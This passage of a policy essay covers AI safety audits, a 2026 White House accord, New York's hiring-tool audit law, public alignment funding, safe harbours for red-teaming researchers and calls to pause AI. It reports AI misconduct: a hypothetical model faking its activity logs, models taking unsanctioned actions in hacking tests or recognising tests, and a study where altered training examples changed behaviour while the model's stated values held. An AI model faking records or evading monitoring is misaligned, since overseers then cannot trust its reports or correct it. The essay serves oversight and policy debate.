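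This is a persuasive case for letting companies choose their methods, but California has built much more of the trusting than of the verifying. Ziosi and colleagues themselves list a stronger system of evaluation and assessment among the things the state still needs. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at the California office that receives incident reports.)

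### How to pass an audit with a bad plan

Even a mandatory audit can miss the most important problem if it only checks whether a company followed its own plan. A hypothetical developer, Halden AI, might make three promises in its plan. It will test whether each model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network, have a safety committee review the results before release, and keep the weights on secured servers.

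After Halden releases four models in a year, an auditor finds both sets of test results for every model, server logs with no sign of intruders, and minutes from four committee meetings. Halden deservedly passes the audit because it did everything it said it would.

But one of the four models fakes its activity logs when it falls behind on a task. Nobody at Halden knows, because the plan contains no alignment test. The auditor doesn't know either, because her job was to check whether Halden had run the tests in its plan. Halden can now truthfully advertise that an independent auditor found that it fully complied with its safety plan.

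If an auditor had been asked whether the plan was adequate, she would have started with the ways Halden's models could cause serious harm and asked how Halden would notice each one. She would have found the gap by reading the plan, before running any tests. She might still have missed the faked logs, since alignment tests are unreliable, but Halden would at least have known that it wasn't checking for them.

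Auditing whether a plan is adequate is harder than auditing whether the company follows it, because the auditor needs a standard to judge the plan against. Financial auditors have accounting rules, but there is no comparable standard for how many scenarios an alignment test needs, so two competent auditors could disagree about Halden's next plan. Compliance audits are also worth doing, because even an excellent plan is useless if the company ignores it.

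Auditors in other industries ask both questions. For a SOC 2 report, which business customers commonly require of software companies, auditors judge whether a company's security controls are suitably designed. In the fuller version, they also judge whether those controls worked over a period of months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar audits for AI. Auditors would verify a company's claims and also compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. They would choose their own measures instead of only validating the company's. Best practice is an imperfect standard, since the whole industry may be neglecting the same problem, but Halden would have failed it because its competitors do run alignment tests.

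### What six companies promised the White House

President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the "four layers of controls and audits" that each company is to set up:

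1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. They also ensure that models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
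4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer is better than one might expect from a document about a page long. It mentions alignment by name, so a company like Halden, with no alignment monitoring, would be breaking its promise. It also covers training, so it applies to more than the models a company releases. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the clause on hacking followed a series of hacking incidents, including four that Anthropic reported.

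The third layer is weaker because the auditor checks whether controls operate "as intended", which means as the company intended. If a company planned to run one short alignment test a month, the auditor could confirm that it did.

The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX took part in place of its subsidiary xAI.

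| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

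The last commitment is weakly worded. Each company "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. More importantly, the companies have set a deadline for hiring an auditor but, as Stan points out, not for finishing an audit. A company could keep its commitment by signing a contract on December 31, before anyone has examined a model.

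The deadlines also come in an awkward order, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the auditors to check. An auditor could use that month to help write the standards, but would then be judging its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this arrangement because a firm that helped design a company's controls has a reason to find that they work.

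Desai also notes that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what makes them independent, or how they should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. OpenAI could presumably name METR as an assessor, but it is unclear whether Goodfire's work for OpenAI would also count. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects more broadly that companies can still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

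The accord also does not require anyone to publish an audit. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence, but the reports go to a committee of the company's own board, so customers cannot tell whether the auditor spent five months interviewing staff or two weeks reading documents.

That would also hurt careful auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market keeps careless auditors from undercutting thorough ones. If buyers see only that an audit took place, a company has little reason to pay for a thorough one. Desai's firm sells AI audits, so both commentaries come from people who stand to gain business from strict rules about who may audit, but they are right about the incentive.

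### How much an auditor takes on trust

Readers of an audit need to know how much of it relies on trusting the company's claims. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

| Level | What the auditor does | Is it possible yet? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | Yes; this is the best of current practice |
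| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, and can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

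At AAL-1, Halden's auditor would read the server logs Halden gave her. At AAL-2, she might copy some logs from the servers herself and interview the engineers who maintain the servers. She could not rule out that Halden had fabricated the logs until AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI. Many of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, and they acknowledge that the two highest levels need research before anyone can use them.

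A level describes how confident an auditor can be, not how good the plan is. If an auditor at AAL-2 checks only the three promises in Halden's plan, her report will describe the same inadequate precautions more reliably. The higher levels are meant to cover more of a company's risks, so in practice an AAL-2 auditor should notice the missing test, but she can report it only if the contract lets her.

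Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when one of those assumptions stops being true. Auditors could review things that change slowly, such as who has the power to stop a release, at regular intervals and again after a new model or a serious incident. Automatic checks would cover whatever changes from day to day. SB 1047's annual audit would have been too infrequent for some of this, and the accord sets no interval.

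### New York City's missing audits

New York City has already tried requiring audits of commercial AI while leaving much of their scope to the companies. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor check each tool for racial and gender bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

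The audit is a simple calculation in which the auditor divides the tool's selection rate for one group by its rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. In discrimination cases, a common rule of thumb is that a ratio below 0.8 may indicate a problem.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for the audit results. Only 18 employers, fewer than 5%, had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice for candidates.

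Wright and colleagues couldn't say how many of the other 373 were breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgement, overrules it or outweighs every other factor. Each employer decides for itself whether its hiring meets that definition. If it concludes that its recruiters still have the main say, it posts nothing, and outsiders can't distinguish it from an employer that uses no such tool or one that is ignoring the law. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and the firms that sell the tools.

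Nearly all the audits that employers posted had ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had good reason to decide the law didn't apply to them, because a rejected candidate's lawyer could use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence. The fines of at most $1,500 per violation were small by comparison, although each day counts as a separate violation.

The city did little to find out which companies were not complying. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible agency had received two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

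Frontier AI companies would find it harder to claim that an audit rule doesn't apply to them. There are only a handful of them, and a threshold based on computing power leaves less room for interpretation than a rule about who has the main say in hiring. But a company that must be audited can still decide which models the auditor sees, which risks count and whether anyone reads the result. The accord leaves all these decisions to the signatories. Local Law 144 also never required an employer to stop using a tool that did badly in its audit, so even full compliance might have left hiring unchanged.

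### The case for a voluntary accord

The companies' promises have some advantages over a law. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but says it leaves questions open. Six competitors accepted the same four layers while Congress was deadlocked. They can update their practices without waiting for a vote, and they agreed to meet regularly to do so. A detailed statute, by contrast, could quickly become outdated. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought technological progress had already made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete.

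Trump defended the agreement as "morally binding" and said it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. That is hard, but METR and Redwood Research learned a great deal about OpenAI's agents once the company gave them access.

Huang argued that innovation and safety do not conflict. That may be true over ten years, but they often conflict in the month before a release, when a thorough audit would delay a product and a competitor is about to launch. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants legal liability and regulation because developers race one another while the public bears the consequences. A promise that each company interprets for itself does little about that race, since a company that commissions a thorough audit falls behind one that commissions a quick one. A common legal minimum would at least impose the same delay on both.

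In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was about half, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. Some of those 11 may have protected their weights well without disclosing it, but the commitments gave the public no way to tell.

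Not all the signatories regard the accord as sufficient. Zuckerberg and Amodei called it a start, and its text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it more as an accomplishment, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Companies could use California's SB 53 to make the accord's promises binding without waiting for Congress. The law penalises large frontier developers that depart from their published frameworks, so if a company copied the accord's four layers into its framework, the attorney general could sue it for dropping one. Nvidia may fall outside the law, but the other five signatories appear to be covered. They may well refuse to add the layers, since the law gives them a reason to promise as little as possible. A company that refused would have to explain why it was willing to make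 a commitment to the president but not to put it in a document that a court can enforce.

### Questions for the accord's auditors

The companies have until December 31 to hire their auditors, so early questions could still affect the contracts. Customers and shareholders can send the following questions to a signatory, and constituents can ask a member of Congress to raise them with the companies at a hearing. Legislators who want to turn the accord into law could require companies to answer them.

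> You have promised to hire an external auditor under the White House accord. Please publish answers to these questions.
>
> 1. What written standard will the auditor judge your controls against, and who wrote it?
> 2. Will the auditor judge whether your controls are adequate, including whether you would notice a model that deceives you, evades monitoring or exceeds its permissions, or only whether the controls work as you intended?
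> 3. Which models does the audit cover, and does it include training and internal use? Which models and risks did you leave out, and why?
> 4. Which findings will the auditor check independently, and which will rely on what you tell it? Which AI Assurance Level is this?
> 5. Did the auditor help design any of the controls it will examine?
> 6. When must the auditor finish? Which events, such as a new model or a serious incident, will make the findings lapse and require a new audit?
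> 7. Will you publish the auditor's scope, methods and main conclusions, including any promise in your safety plan that was too vague to check?
> 8. When the auditor finds a weakness, how long do you have to fix it, and will the auditor confirm that the fix works? If your board committee rejects a finding, will you say so publicly?
> 9. Will you add the accord's four layers to the safety framework that you publish under California's SB 53, so that you face a penalty if you abandon them?

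## Public money, computing power and legal protection for independent researchers

Alignment tests are still unreliable, and improving them takes research, much of which AI companies now pay for. Governments could pay for more of it, but researchers also need suitable models to study, enough computing power, and some assurance that a company won't close their accounts or sue them for testing its product.

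### Britain's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, in July 2025. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment "urgent and under-resourced" in the UK government's announcement. The fund started with £15 million and had grown to £27 million when the institute announced the first 60 grants, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million) of that. Other backers include the Canadian and Australian governments, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several charities.

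UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out the goals of preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and of designing systems that don't try. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. In one funded project, LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. In another, a group of economists is studying what rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control. Stanford's management science and engineering department describes a third project, to model mathematically how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system.

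More than 800 applicants asked for money, and about one in 13 got it. The other 740 may not all have deserved funding, so the 41 proposals that the institute shortlisted and then turned down are a better guide to what extra money could buy. At the average grant of £450,000, they would have cost about £18 million.

The terms of UK AISI's Alignment Project grants have two weaknesses. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder review and score applications by its own criteria, so companies can influence which research on their own products goes ahead. The guidance also requires a final report to the fund but doesn't mention a duty to publish it, though individual grant agreements may add one.

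The institute promised to open a second round in the summer of 2026. The fund's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, now says that a similar programme is unlikely this year, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Lack of money isn't the reason. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised the institute another £120 million in October. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) lists the purposes as testing AI systems, research and technical standards. The institute could spend all £120 million on its own staff, so constituents who ask only for "more money for AI safety" could get what they asked for without any new grants going to outside researchers.

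### An early result

One of the first results comes from a test of a technique called alignment midtraining. Before using examples to teach a model how to behave, developers train it on many documents about the values they want it to have. They hope it will then behave well in situations the examples don't cover.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading runs to ships' crews. They trained one model on documents about clerks who follow a charter for sharing out the work, and another on documents about clerks who maximise profit. Both models then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. In tests where they favoured different crews, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time.

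The researchers then repeated the second stage with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour profit over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

Midtraining helped somewhat. When the examples left out two of the charter's seven rules, a model that had read about the charter still followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that hadn't. But 53% is far too unreliable for a rule that matters.

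This is the kind of result public money should pay for, because a company has little reason to advertise that a popular safety technique is fragile. The result is limited, though, because the invented world is simple and the researchers ran most versions of the experiment only once to save time and computing power. Baines and colleagues expect the leading companies to have more effective methods that outsiders don't know about. The paper can't show whether midtraining works on Claude or GPT-6 Astra, and only someone with access to those companies' training could find out.

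### What an average grant buys

Suppose a team receives a two-year grant of £450,000, the average amount. If each researcher costs £90,000 a year, including taxes and overheads, two researchers cost £360,000 over the two years. That leaves £90,000 for computing.

*Which Geometry on Which Layer?* (2026), a study of training algorithms, reports its computing use unusually fully. The project used about 2,500 hours on GPUs, the processors that train most AI models. A single run of its largest model, which has a billion parameters, took about 140 hours. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that a GPU rents for £2 an hour and that the cost of a run rises in proportion to the model's size.

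| Experiment | GPU-hours | Cost | How many £90,000 would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of the billion-parameter model | 140 | £280 | 321 |
| The whole study | 2,500 | £5,000 | 18 |
| One run of a model 100 times larger, on the same amount of text | 14,000 | £28,000 | 3 |
| One run at SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations | About 69 million | About £139 million | None |

The last row assumes that each GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. The run would cost about five times as much as the whole Alignment Project.

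Salaries are by far the largest cost of small experiments, but computing costs rise quickly as experiments get larger. To find out whether a training method works, researchers have to compare models trained with and without it. Three runs of each at the 100-billion-parameter scale would cost £168,000, nearly as much as employing one researcher for two years. Baines and colleagues avoided much of this cost by starting from models that other developers had already trained, but still couldn't afford many repeats.

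Smaller grants leave even less money for computing. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects in the programme each receive up to $165,000 a year. That might pay for one researcher and a few small experiments.

A fund can therefore achieve a lot by providing computing power directly. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported at the launch that the Alignment Project would offer up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. Public supercomputers are another source. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) states in its acknowledgements that the research was possible only because a centre in Bristol provided access to its Isambard supercomputer.

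### American grants and California's unfunded cluster

American federal support is more scattered. The White House called for similar funding a week before Britain launched its project, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's academic research, started a programme on safe AI systems in 2023, partly with philanthropic money. Its general programmes help too. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), for example, drew on an NSF graduate fellowship and money from the charity Schmidt Sciences.

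Much federal AI money is for applying AI. AAU, an association of research universities, describes recent Energy Department awards for AI projects in nuclear energy, mineral extraction, chip design and fusion. These projects may all be worthwhile, but they aren't meant to show whether an AI system will do what its developers intend.

California's SB 53 provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others, but the state had not funded the plan by spring 2026. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, this part of the law takes effect only when the legislature budgets money for it. The UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group, listed the money as pending in March 2026 and said in May that the state could not form the 14-member consortium without it. The consortium's report is due on January 1, 2027, after which the consortium dissolves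 whether or not anyone builds the cluster.

People who want to donate may want to check who receives the money, because a private nonprofit is also called CalCompute. In July it sought donations to research a framework report for the legislature. It says it is not a government agency, and donations to it don't fund the state's cluster. A letter to the new governor may help the cluster more, since he has to propose a budget by January 10.

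### Spending while regulation is stuck

Fox (2025) argues in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* that governments should fund alignment research when they can't pass stricter rules. Research funding needs less public support than regulation, and both parties can agree on preventing cyberattacks and engineered pandemics. Alignment research is also cheap, with Fox estimating that worldwide spending, including by companies, was less than $400 million a year. If the 11 countries with AI safety institutes put one percent of their governments' research budgets into a shared fund, spending would rise almost tenfold.

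Fox argues that a large, well-funded research effort would be useful even if it failed to solve alignment, because legislators would learn that they couldn't count on a technical solution. This is a good argument if someone defines failure in advance. Otherwise, people could treat each year of disappointing results as a reason to fund more research.

Part of the case is out of date. Fox wrote that the public was "asleep on AI", but by autumn 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Legislators now have less excuse for offering research money in place of rules. Congress still hasn't required safety tests, though, and there is no need to delay grants until it does.

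The main objection is that without access to frontier models, researchers will spend the money studying the wrong ones. OpenAI itself says that independent researchers often find it difficult to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. If a company's newest model misbehaves because of how the company trained it, researchers may never find the cause by doing more studies of a small public model.

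That objection is strong for only some research. Researchers don't need a company's permission to work on mathematical theory or collect data on what people want from AI. They can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download, to plant faults and practise finding them, develop interpretability tools, and try to break a proposed safety technique. If a technique fails on a simple model, its supporters should have to explain why it would work on a more complicated one.

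Other questions do need a company's own model, such as why a particular model broke its rules, whether its developer's training caused the problem, and whether the fix worked. In July 2026, models took unsanctioned actions during the UK institute's own hacking tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's subsequent investigation of Anthropic's Mythos 5. A university team without access to Mythos 5 could not have done this work, even with a generous grant.

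### When testing breaks the terms of service

Researchers can study some company models through ordinary accounts, but they risk having those accounts suspended, which can end a project halfway through. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid users from getting around safeguards. Someone testing whether a chatbot will help make a weapon also sends the same messages as someone who wants the weapon, and automatic filters can't easily distinguish between them.

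A lawsuit is less likely but more frightening. A company could claim breach of contract, or sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers. It might also use section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking digital locks on copyrighted work. Defending against even a weak case could cost a graduate student more than their grant.

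*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and 22 co-authors, argues that fear of suspension or legal action discourages useful research. One co-author, the artist Reid Southen, had lost access to the image generator Midjourney after showing that it would reproduce frames from well-known films. The paper proposes a safe harbour for such research. Companies' own access programmes are a poor substitute because the company chooses who gets in.

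Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue over good-faith safety research that follows reasonable rules for disclosing flaws. Under the technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend accounts for such research. To keep criminals from posing as researchers, universities or nonprofits could vet people in advance, and a suspended researcher could appeal to an independent reviewer. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

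Companies and officials have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its protection for security researchers to some academic safety research after seeing a draft of it. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. But in October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from section 1201 for this research, mainly because the obstacles came from companies' terms and account bans, which an exemption wouldn't remove.

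The European Union's code of practice goes further. Signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent evaluators who follow certain conditions, such as not misusing people's private data. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. But the promise covers evaluators the company has admitted under its own criteria, so a student with an ordinary account may have no protection. California's SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, so it doesn't cover the student either.

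A safe harbour would cost companies little and let many more people look for problems, though it wouldn't let them see a model's weights or training data. The Alignment Project would be a good place to start, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already help to fund it. The UK institute could ask each company to promise not to sue grant holders or close their accounts for research the fund has approved.

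### Alignment research that makes things worse

Some alignment research can increase risk. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes four ways this can happen and suggests remedies for each.

| Problem | How it happens | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Relative progress | The work makes AI more capable faster than it makes AI safer | Fund work that mainly reduces large-scale risks; consider sharing some findings only with safety groups |
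| False sense of security | People believe a system is safe and stop taking precautions | Use outside auditors; say whether a method will still work on more capable systems; keep the ability to withdraw a model |
| Dangerous valley | A system becomes safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it, but not safe enough for society | Let regulators block releases; limit who can deploy dangerous systems |
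| Bad principal | The system faithfully obeys someone who wants to do harm | Keep powerful systems away from malicious people; punish misuse |

A model that does what its developer intends is also a better product, so companies already have a strong reason to pay for research that makes this happen. Public money may only replace what they would have spent. Guest and colleagues want governments to fund work that greatly reduces accidents and misuse relative to how much more useful it makes AI.

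One of the Alignment Project's grants shows how hard it is to choose which research to fund. A team at Stanford is studying a training method whose results may be easier to predict, which could help developers steer models towards safer behaviour. The team will also test whether a technical change speeds up training and improves performance. If only the second part succeeds, a public safety fund will have helped companies build more capable models. The institute needn't refuse the grant because of this risk, but it should publish why it expects the safety benefit to be larger.

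False confidence is easier to guard against, because a fund can pay people to attack safety methods as well as invent them. The midtraining study did this. Such work would do much less good if the fund published only its successes.

Grants can do little about the last two problems, which need laws on who may release or use a model. Restricting some findings also conflicts with the aim of publishing everything. A reasonable compromise is to publish by default and have the public funder decide on exceptions, rather than the company whose model looks bad. Guest and colleagues still expect public support for alignment to be highly beneficial if funders take these precautions.

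### A grant programme to ask for

An American could send the following to their members of Congress. The amount, $100 million, is a judgement, but it would pay for about 165 grants of the average British size at the October 2026 exchange rate. A British constituent could ask the AI Security Institute for the same terms, and a Californian could ask the governor to fund CalCompute and reserve part of it for safety research.

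> Please give the National Science Foundation $100 million a year for grants to university and nonprofit researchers who are independent of AI companies. The grants should fund research into why AI systems deceive people, evade oversight or exceed their permissions, and how to detect and prevent this. They should include enough computing power to repeat important experiments, and some should fund attempts to break existing safety methods. Applicants should explain how their work could make AI more capable or create false confidence, and why they expect the safety benefit to outweigh those risks. AI companies may contribute money or computing power but should not help choose the projects. When a project needs a company's own model, the foundation should arrange access before funding the work. Grant holders should publish their results, including failures, within six months of finishing, along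 with their code and data where the law allows. Only the foundation should be able to approve exceptions, for details that would help someone cause serious harm, and it should disclose each one publicly. Please also protect researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions when they test AI models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly.

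## Calls to slow down, stop or build an off switch

Alignment research can take years, and AI companies release new models every few months. Many people therefore want companies to slow down, to stop, or at least to be able to switch a model off in an emergency. These demands get a lot of attention, but few specify what a company would have to stop doing or what would allow it to start again.

### What people have asked for

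In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company agreed. In October 2025 the institute called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon reported over 50,000 signatories, but companies carried on.

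On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so that slowing down would be possible later. They were worried that AI systems would soon do most of the research that produces the next systems, and that progress would then be too fast for anyone to control. They didn't ask for AI to be slowed down, though Mission Local describes the letter that way.

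The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) gives in its title the number of people who signed the open letter on its first day. The blogger Simon Willison later put the total at 1,324. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces a rough count by company, in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff signed. OpenAI and Anthropic also officially endorsed the letter.

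On September 3, five state legislators called on all frontier labs to "immediately establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties can verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The other signatories were Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois and Scott Wiener of California. They want the labs to work together until progress on alignment and safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. They turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Nine days later Amodei urged the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported a voluntary slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

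Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on September 23 that would permanently ban superintelligence (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It would also pause development of the most advanced AI systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules, and would then require federal approval to deploy one. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Several current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

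| Appeal | Addressed to | What it asks for | What would end the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | US government | Tools for slowing AI research later | It doesn't ask for one yet |
| State legislators' statement | AI companies | A joint agreement on pace that outsiders can verify | Safety progress overtaking capability progress |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Congress | A pause on the most advanced systems; a ban on superintelligence | New federal rules would end the pause; the ban is permanent |

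None of these conditions is a test result. The legislators' condition comes closest, but they don't say how to measure progress on alignment, so a company could announce at any time that it had done enough. The bill's pause would end when officials published their rules, even if no one understood the models better by then.

The ban could send people to prison, but its definition leaves a lot of doubt about which systems are illegal. It applies to a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", or one capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. A prosecutor and a company could easily disagree about the first part, because a model can beat every mathematician at some problems and still fail at things a child can do. Nobody could safely run a full test of the second part.

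The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress and will lapse in January if it doesn't. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders again called for a pause and said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

### Does alignment need more time?

The case for slowing down as a way to advance alignment has three premises:

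1. Alignment needs more time than companies' current plans allow.
2. Slowing down would provide that time.
3. People would use the time for alignment.

Decent evidence supports the first claim. One Google DeepMind employee who signed the July letter wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters." This is even harder to test when models recognise tests, and GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

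But nobody knows how much time is needed. An OpenAI signatory thinks developers must keep investing in alignment rather than expect to solve it once. If so, a pause "until alignment is solved" would never end. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, criticises the letter because he thinks security measures and oversight would be futile against an AI that was rapidly improving itself. He also says that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers were having that argument about it.

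If Soares is right, a few extra months of ordinary safety work would achieve very little, and only a prohibition makes sense. But a permanent ban would give up a great deal to avoid a problem people could have managed if alignment is more like computer security. The first premise is probably true, but a legislator can't use it to decide whether to ask for six months or twenty years.

### Would slowing down provide the time?

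The economist Christian Catalini asked about the July letter, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" The signatories partly agree, saying that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to prisoners who would all do better by cooperating but each have a reason not to.

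A leading company that slows down alone can delay the frontier by at most its lead over a rival that won't slow down, however long it holds back. Suppose the lead is six months. If the leader stops completely, the rival catches up in six months. If the leader continues at half speed, the rival needs twelve months, but the leader makes six months' worth of progress in that time, so it has again given up only six. In general, if the lead is *L* months and the leader continues at a fraction *s* of its normal pace, the rival catches up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months, by which time the leader has given up (1 − *s*) × *L*/(1 − *s*) = *L* months of progress.

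This assumes that the rival's pace doesn't depend on the leader's. Some developers rely on distillation, which means training their models on a stronger model's answers. They would slow down too if the leaders released nothing new, so the delay could be longer than the lead.

Wiener has stopped short of calling for a full pause, partly because "countless" open models are already free to download. A pause can't recall those models, but their existence is more a reason to prepare for what they can do than to build stronger ones. Developers who keep publishing new models pose the same problem for a pause as any other rivals.

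An agreement between rivals would provide more time, if they could check that everyone was keeping to it. Very large training runs are hard to hide. A run at SB 53's threshold, for example, would take 100,000 GPUs about a month. An inspector could find a building with that many GPUs, but would need the company's logs to tell whether they were training a new model or answering customers' questions. METR already works inside Anthropic, so such checks seem feasible at willing American companies. Checking a company in another country would require tools that, according to the employees' letter, don't exist yet.

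Smaller experiments are much easier to hide, and a better training method found in one of them could make the next large run far more productive. Another difficulty is that agreements between competitors to hold back their products can break antitrust law, as one OpenAI signatory noted. The state legislators' statement can't exempt anyone from that law, but Congress could.

California's November recommendations include a narrower slowdown, giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the Governor of California describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. This targets what the employees fear most, but a company could get around that definition by having one person approve everything the model proposed. Another recommendation, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026),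 would make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This is a better starting point because an auditor could compare that figure with the company's records, and a cap could later refer to it.

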